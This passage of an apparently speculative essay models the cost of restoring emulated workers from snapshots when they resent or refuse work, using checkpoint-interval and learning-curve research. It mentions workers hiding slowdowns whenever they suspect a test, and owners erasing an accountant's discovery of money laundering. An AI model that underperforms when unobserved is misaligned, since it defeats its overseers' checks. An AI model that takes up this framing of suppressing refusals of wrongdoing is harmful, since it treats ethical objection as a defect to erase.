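Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, refined the rule and tested it on simulated machines. One machine failed every 24 hours on average and took five minutes to save its state. Young's formula gives an interval of 120 minutes, and Daly's more exact version gives 117. At two-hour intervals, the machine would spend about 4 percent of its time saving and another 4 percent repeating lost work. In Daly's fuller model, restart time does not affect the best interval.

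Suppose an emulated worker runs round the clock and refuses once every 90 days, and that saving a snapshot takes one second of running time. The best interval between snapshots is then about 66 minutes, and the owner would lose an average of 33 minutes of work per refusal. If nothing else were lost, restoration would barely reduce the worker's output.

### Why frequent snapshots don't limit the loss

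Young's rule assumes that a failure is obvious as soon as it happens, but resistance often goes unnoticed at first. If the worker began to resent the project on day 30 and refused on day 90, a snapshot from an hour before the refusal would contain two months of resentment. The owner would have to restore a snapshot from day 30 or earlier.

Engineers have a similar problem with silent errors, which corrupt data well before anyone notices. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, calculate the average time lost to each one as

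T/2 + μ + D + R

where T is the interval between checkpoints, μ is the average delay before anyone detects the error, and D and R are the downtime and the time needed to recover. Only T/2 depends on how often the machine saves. In the worker's case μ is 60 days, so saving every five minutes instead of every hour would reduce a loss of 60 days by less than half an hour.

Aupy and colleagues showed that slower error detection does not change the best interval between checkpoints, which is still the one Young's rule gives. The delay adds the same lost time to every error whatever the schedule. Earlier researchers had wrongly concluded that slower detection called for longer intervals.

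Using the formula also requires knowing when the error began. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015) points out that this is often impossible, and that without special methods the only remedy is to restart the calculation from the beginning. The owner would then have to return the worker to day 0 and lose 30 days of learning that came before the resentment.

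An owner could instead try older and older snapshots until one worked. *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) describes a system that recovers this way, sometimes after several attempts. With a worker, each attempt could take weeks. Suppose the owner goes back ten days at a time, and every copy that already has the grievance refuses again on reaching day 90. If the copies from days 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 all have it, they would use a total of 150 working days before the owner tried the snapshot from day 30. The owner would keep whatever useful work they did, but going straight to day 0 would probably waste less time.

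Saving more often can make matters worse if storage is limited. A hundred hourly snapshots go back only about four days, while a hundred daily ones go back more than three months. An owner could avoid this by keeping a few old snapshots and deleting most of the recent ones.

Aupy and colleagues also consider checking the data just before each checkpoint, so that the latest verified checkpoint is always sound. An owner could similarly stage an order and keep the snapshot only if the worker obeyed. But the test would show only how the worker responded to that order on that day.

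Slow work is hard to detect even in machines. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 processors in which some machines slowed down but kept running. The operators had no measure of speed at each step, so they found the slow machines only by noticing that some sessions ran faster than others. An emulated worker that was holding back could be even harder to detect, because it might work normally whenever it suspected a test.

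### How much learning the worker loses

Going back 60 or 90 days would matter little if the worker could regain its skill in a week. A learning curve shows how quickly people get faster with practice. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, writes the relationship as

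L = AEᶿ

where L is the labour per aircraft, A is a constant, E is experience and θ is a negative number that sets the speed of learning. For Wright's 20 percent curve, θ is about −0.32, because 2 to the power −0.32 is 0.8.

Suppose a worker's experience of a new project is the number of days it has spent on it. Going from 100 days to 1,600 takes four doublings, each of which multiplies the time per task by 0.8, so a worker with 1,600 days needs only 41 percent as long for each task (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). A worker whose owner never lets it get past day 100 therefore takes at least 2.4 times as long per task as one with 1,600 days.

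The same ratio applies to total output. On this curve, sixteen runs of 100 days would produce 41 percent as much as one unbroken run of 1,600 days. If experience depends on tasks completed instead of days worked, the unbroken run would produce about 3.7 times as much as the sixteen short runs, because a faster worker also gets more practice each day.

These results depend heavily on the rate of learning and on how long it continues.

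| Time saved by each doubling of experience | Day-100 worker's time per task, relative to day 1,600 | The same, if learning stops at day 200 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| 20% | 2.4 times | 1.25 times |
| 30% | 4.2 times | 1.4 times |

Even without a limit, the learning curve flattens as the days pass. A worker at day 100 needs another 100 days to gain a further 20 percent saving, while a worker at day 800 needs another 800. Repeated restoration keeps returning the worker to the steep part of the curve, where each day of experience brings the largest saving.

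The largest gains from experience can come early. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) followed nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant that had just introduced a redesigned model and a new way of working. Defects fell by more than 80 percent in the first eight weeks, then more slowly. The plant had made the previous model for over six years, and by the end its defect rate was much lower and hardly changing. These figures measure mistakes, not speed, but they suggest that a worker restored after several years in such a job could regain much of its performance within months.

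Related experience in the snapshot would also reduce the loss. If the worker had the equivalent of 500 days' practice on day 0, the comparison would be between 600 and 2,100 days of experience, and the restored worker would take about 1.5 times as long per task instead of 2.4 times.

Learning also weakens the case for preventive restoration. In the earlier model of a worker whose grievance grew with time, restoring it every 20 days made refusals much rarer. If that worker also learned along a 20 percent curve, starting with no relevant experience, the 20-day schedule would reduce its average daily output by about 42 percent. The schedule would be worthwhile only if each refusal lost the owner more than about 34 days of work at the speed the worker reaches on day 100, in addition to the lost learning.

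### What the organisation remembers

A restored worker might not have to rediscover everything its predecessor learned. The plant in Levitt and colleagues' study added a second shift seven weeks after production of the new car began. The second-shift workers trained for a week by watching people do the same jobs.

The second shift started nearly two months after the first but made fewer mistakes almost from its first day. Absences had only a small effect on defects.

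Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of the learning was in the plant's equipment and organisation, not in individual workers. An owner who restored an assembly worker to day 0 would keep the improved tools and procedures, and the worker might need only a week of watching to catch up.

Aircraft production seems to depend more on what workers remember. Benkard studied the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about one-sixth as many as the first, but later planes took more. Benkard attributes the increase to organisational forgetting, in which a firm loses experience as people leave, change jobs or fall out of practice. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and under the union's seniority rules one vacancy could move as many as ten people into new jobs.

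Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept 96 percent of its experience from one month to the next, which leaves 61 percent after a year. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that such estimates overstate forgetting. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, they found that shortages of parts and labour explained much of the rise in costs. They also found that costs rose slightly around strikes at Lockheed and its rival McDonnell Douglas but soon returned to normal, perhaps because managers had stayed at work and kept their knowledge of production.

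Estimates of forgetting in American shipyards during the Second World War have fallen even further. Argote, Beckman and Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards lost 15 to 25 percent of their knowledge each month, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At those rates, only 3 to 14 percent would remain after a year. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used records from the National Archives and found much lower rates, which "may well be zero". *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes a later summary that puts Thompson's estimate at 3 to 6 percent a month, which would leave roughly half to two-thirds of the knowledge after a year.

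Forgetting also happens outside old factories. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, found it in ambulance companies. But the corrections to the aircraft and shipyard figures suggest that organisations can keep much of what they know when people leave or stop practising. That is encouraging for an owner planning restorations, but a restored worker, unlike a returning striker who is only out of practice, has no memory of anything it practised after the snapshot.

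An owner could also archive a skilled worker when orders fell and load it years later with its skill intact, which no shipyard could do, but the job might have changed by then. Benkard estimates that only about 70 percent of production tasks overlapped between two versions of the L-1011. Suppose 100 days of experience on an old version counted as 70 on the new one. If a worker's time per task fell 20 percent with each doubling of experience, it would take about 12 percent longer per task than if all 100 days had counted.

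### The cost of notes

After each restoration, someone has to brief the worker on what the organisation remembers. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on training AI models with more than 100,000 processors, notes that Young's rule works best when repeated work is the main loss. When restarting takes up more time, operators do better to maximise the share of time that the system is running. For an emulated worker, briefing is the equivalent of restarting. If briefing takes five days, it takes up a quarter of the worker's time when the owner restores it every 20 days, compared with 5 percent when the owner restores it every 100 days.

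Briefings also tend to get longer, as critics of the plan to reset a scientist every hour pointed out. Suppose each version runs for an hour and starts by reading all the earlier notes, and every hour of new work adds notes that take two minutes to read. The first version works for 60 minutes, the second for 58 and the third for about 56. The 21st spends about half its hour reading.

If T is the time between resets and f is the reading time per unit of work, version n has

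T(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

left for new work. Added up over every future version, the total can never exceed T/f. For the scientist that is 30 hours of new work, however many times the owner resets it. With a 40-hour week between resets, the limit rises to 1,200 hours.

Instead of reading every note, the scientist could keep a short summary and look up the rest when needed, though it might repeat a failed experiment because it didn't know there was anything to look up. The owner could also save a new snapshot after the scientist finished reading, so that later versions wouldn't have to read the same notes. This is close to Shulman's suggestion of saving a worker once it has learned the particulars of a task. But the saved scientist would be older after each round of reading, and the snapshot would include whatever it came to feel about the notes.

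Notes also record facts better than they record skill. Benkard says that learning in aircraft and shipbuilding comes mainly from workers repeating their tasks. A restored worker could read in an hour which method its predecessor had settled on, but might need weeks of practice to use it as quickly.

### Copies that last a day

Hanson expects most emulated work to go to spurs, his term for day-long copies, which never have to catch up in this way. He estimates that spurs would cost a half to a third as much as workers who also need time to rest, but accepts that they miss the chance to learn from their tasks.

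The learning curve gives a rough estimate of when that trade is worthwhile. On a 20 percent curve, a worker needs nearly nine times as much experience to halve its time per task, and about thirty times as much to cut it to a third. If the spurs came from a snapshot with 100 days' experience, a long-lived worker would match their cost per task only after about 860 days if it had to halve its time, or about 3,000 if it had to cut it to a third. The owner could delay that point further by training a new original and copying it.

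The more copies share a worker's training, the less time it adds per copy. If an owner trained one worker for 1,600 days and then ran 100,000 copies for a day each, the training would add only 1.6 percent to the copies' running time. Hanson expects employers to want trainees whose results vary widely, so that they can copy the best, but workers whose results vary little. Shulman imagines testing different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, using the most successful as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest.

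This moves the risk of resistance to the original. To reach 1,600 days of experience, it has to go that long without a full restoration, and every copy would inherit any grievance the original formed during that time.

Shulman suggests a severalfold gain from copying workers at their peak, but neither Shulman nor Hanson has data from emulations to test their estimates. Their figures also assume that no copy ends before finishing its task, whereas an owner who restores a worker in the middle of a refusal ends the current copy with its task unfinished.

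### Cheap and expensive jobs

An owner loses the least by restoring a worker when the job is short, doesn't depend on other jobs and leaves its whole result outside the worker's mind. For example, an emulated translator might spend an hour on each document. The finished translations are saved in files, so if the translator refuses a document, the owner can start again from a snapshot taken when the translator already knew both languages. At most, the owner loses an hour's work and whatever the translator had learned about the client's preferences.

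A programmer's job is harder to restart. The code and any tests survive, but the reasons for many decisions may exist only in the programmer's memory. A negotiator may lose more, because the other side will remember months of conversations that the restored negotiator does not. Jobs that take years to learn are the most expensive to restart from the beginning, as the FAA found when it rebuilt its workforce of air traffic controllers. Restoring a controller to a snapshot taken after qualification would avoid most of that cost.

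An owner could lose less work with each restoration by dividing some long jobs into short ones. Somebody would still have to decide how the parts fit together and remember why. That planner would need months of continuous memory, so restoring it after a refusal would lose far more work and learning than restoring any of the workers doing the parts.

Restoring the accountant who discovers money laundering after two months has another drawback. The accountant is useful because of what it has learned about the company's books, and the quickest way to replace that knowledge is to give the restored accountant the same invoices that revealed the laundering. If the owner withholds them, the accountant will take longer to learn the job and may never be able to do it properly.
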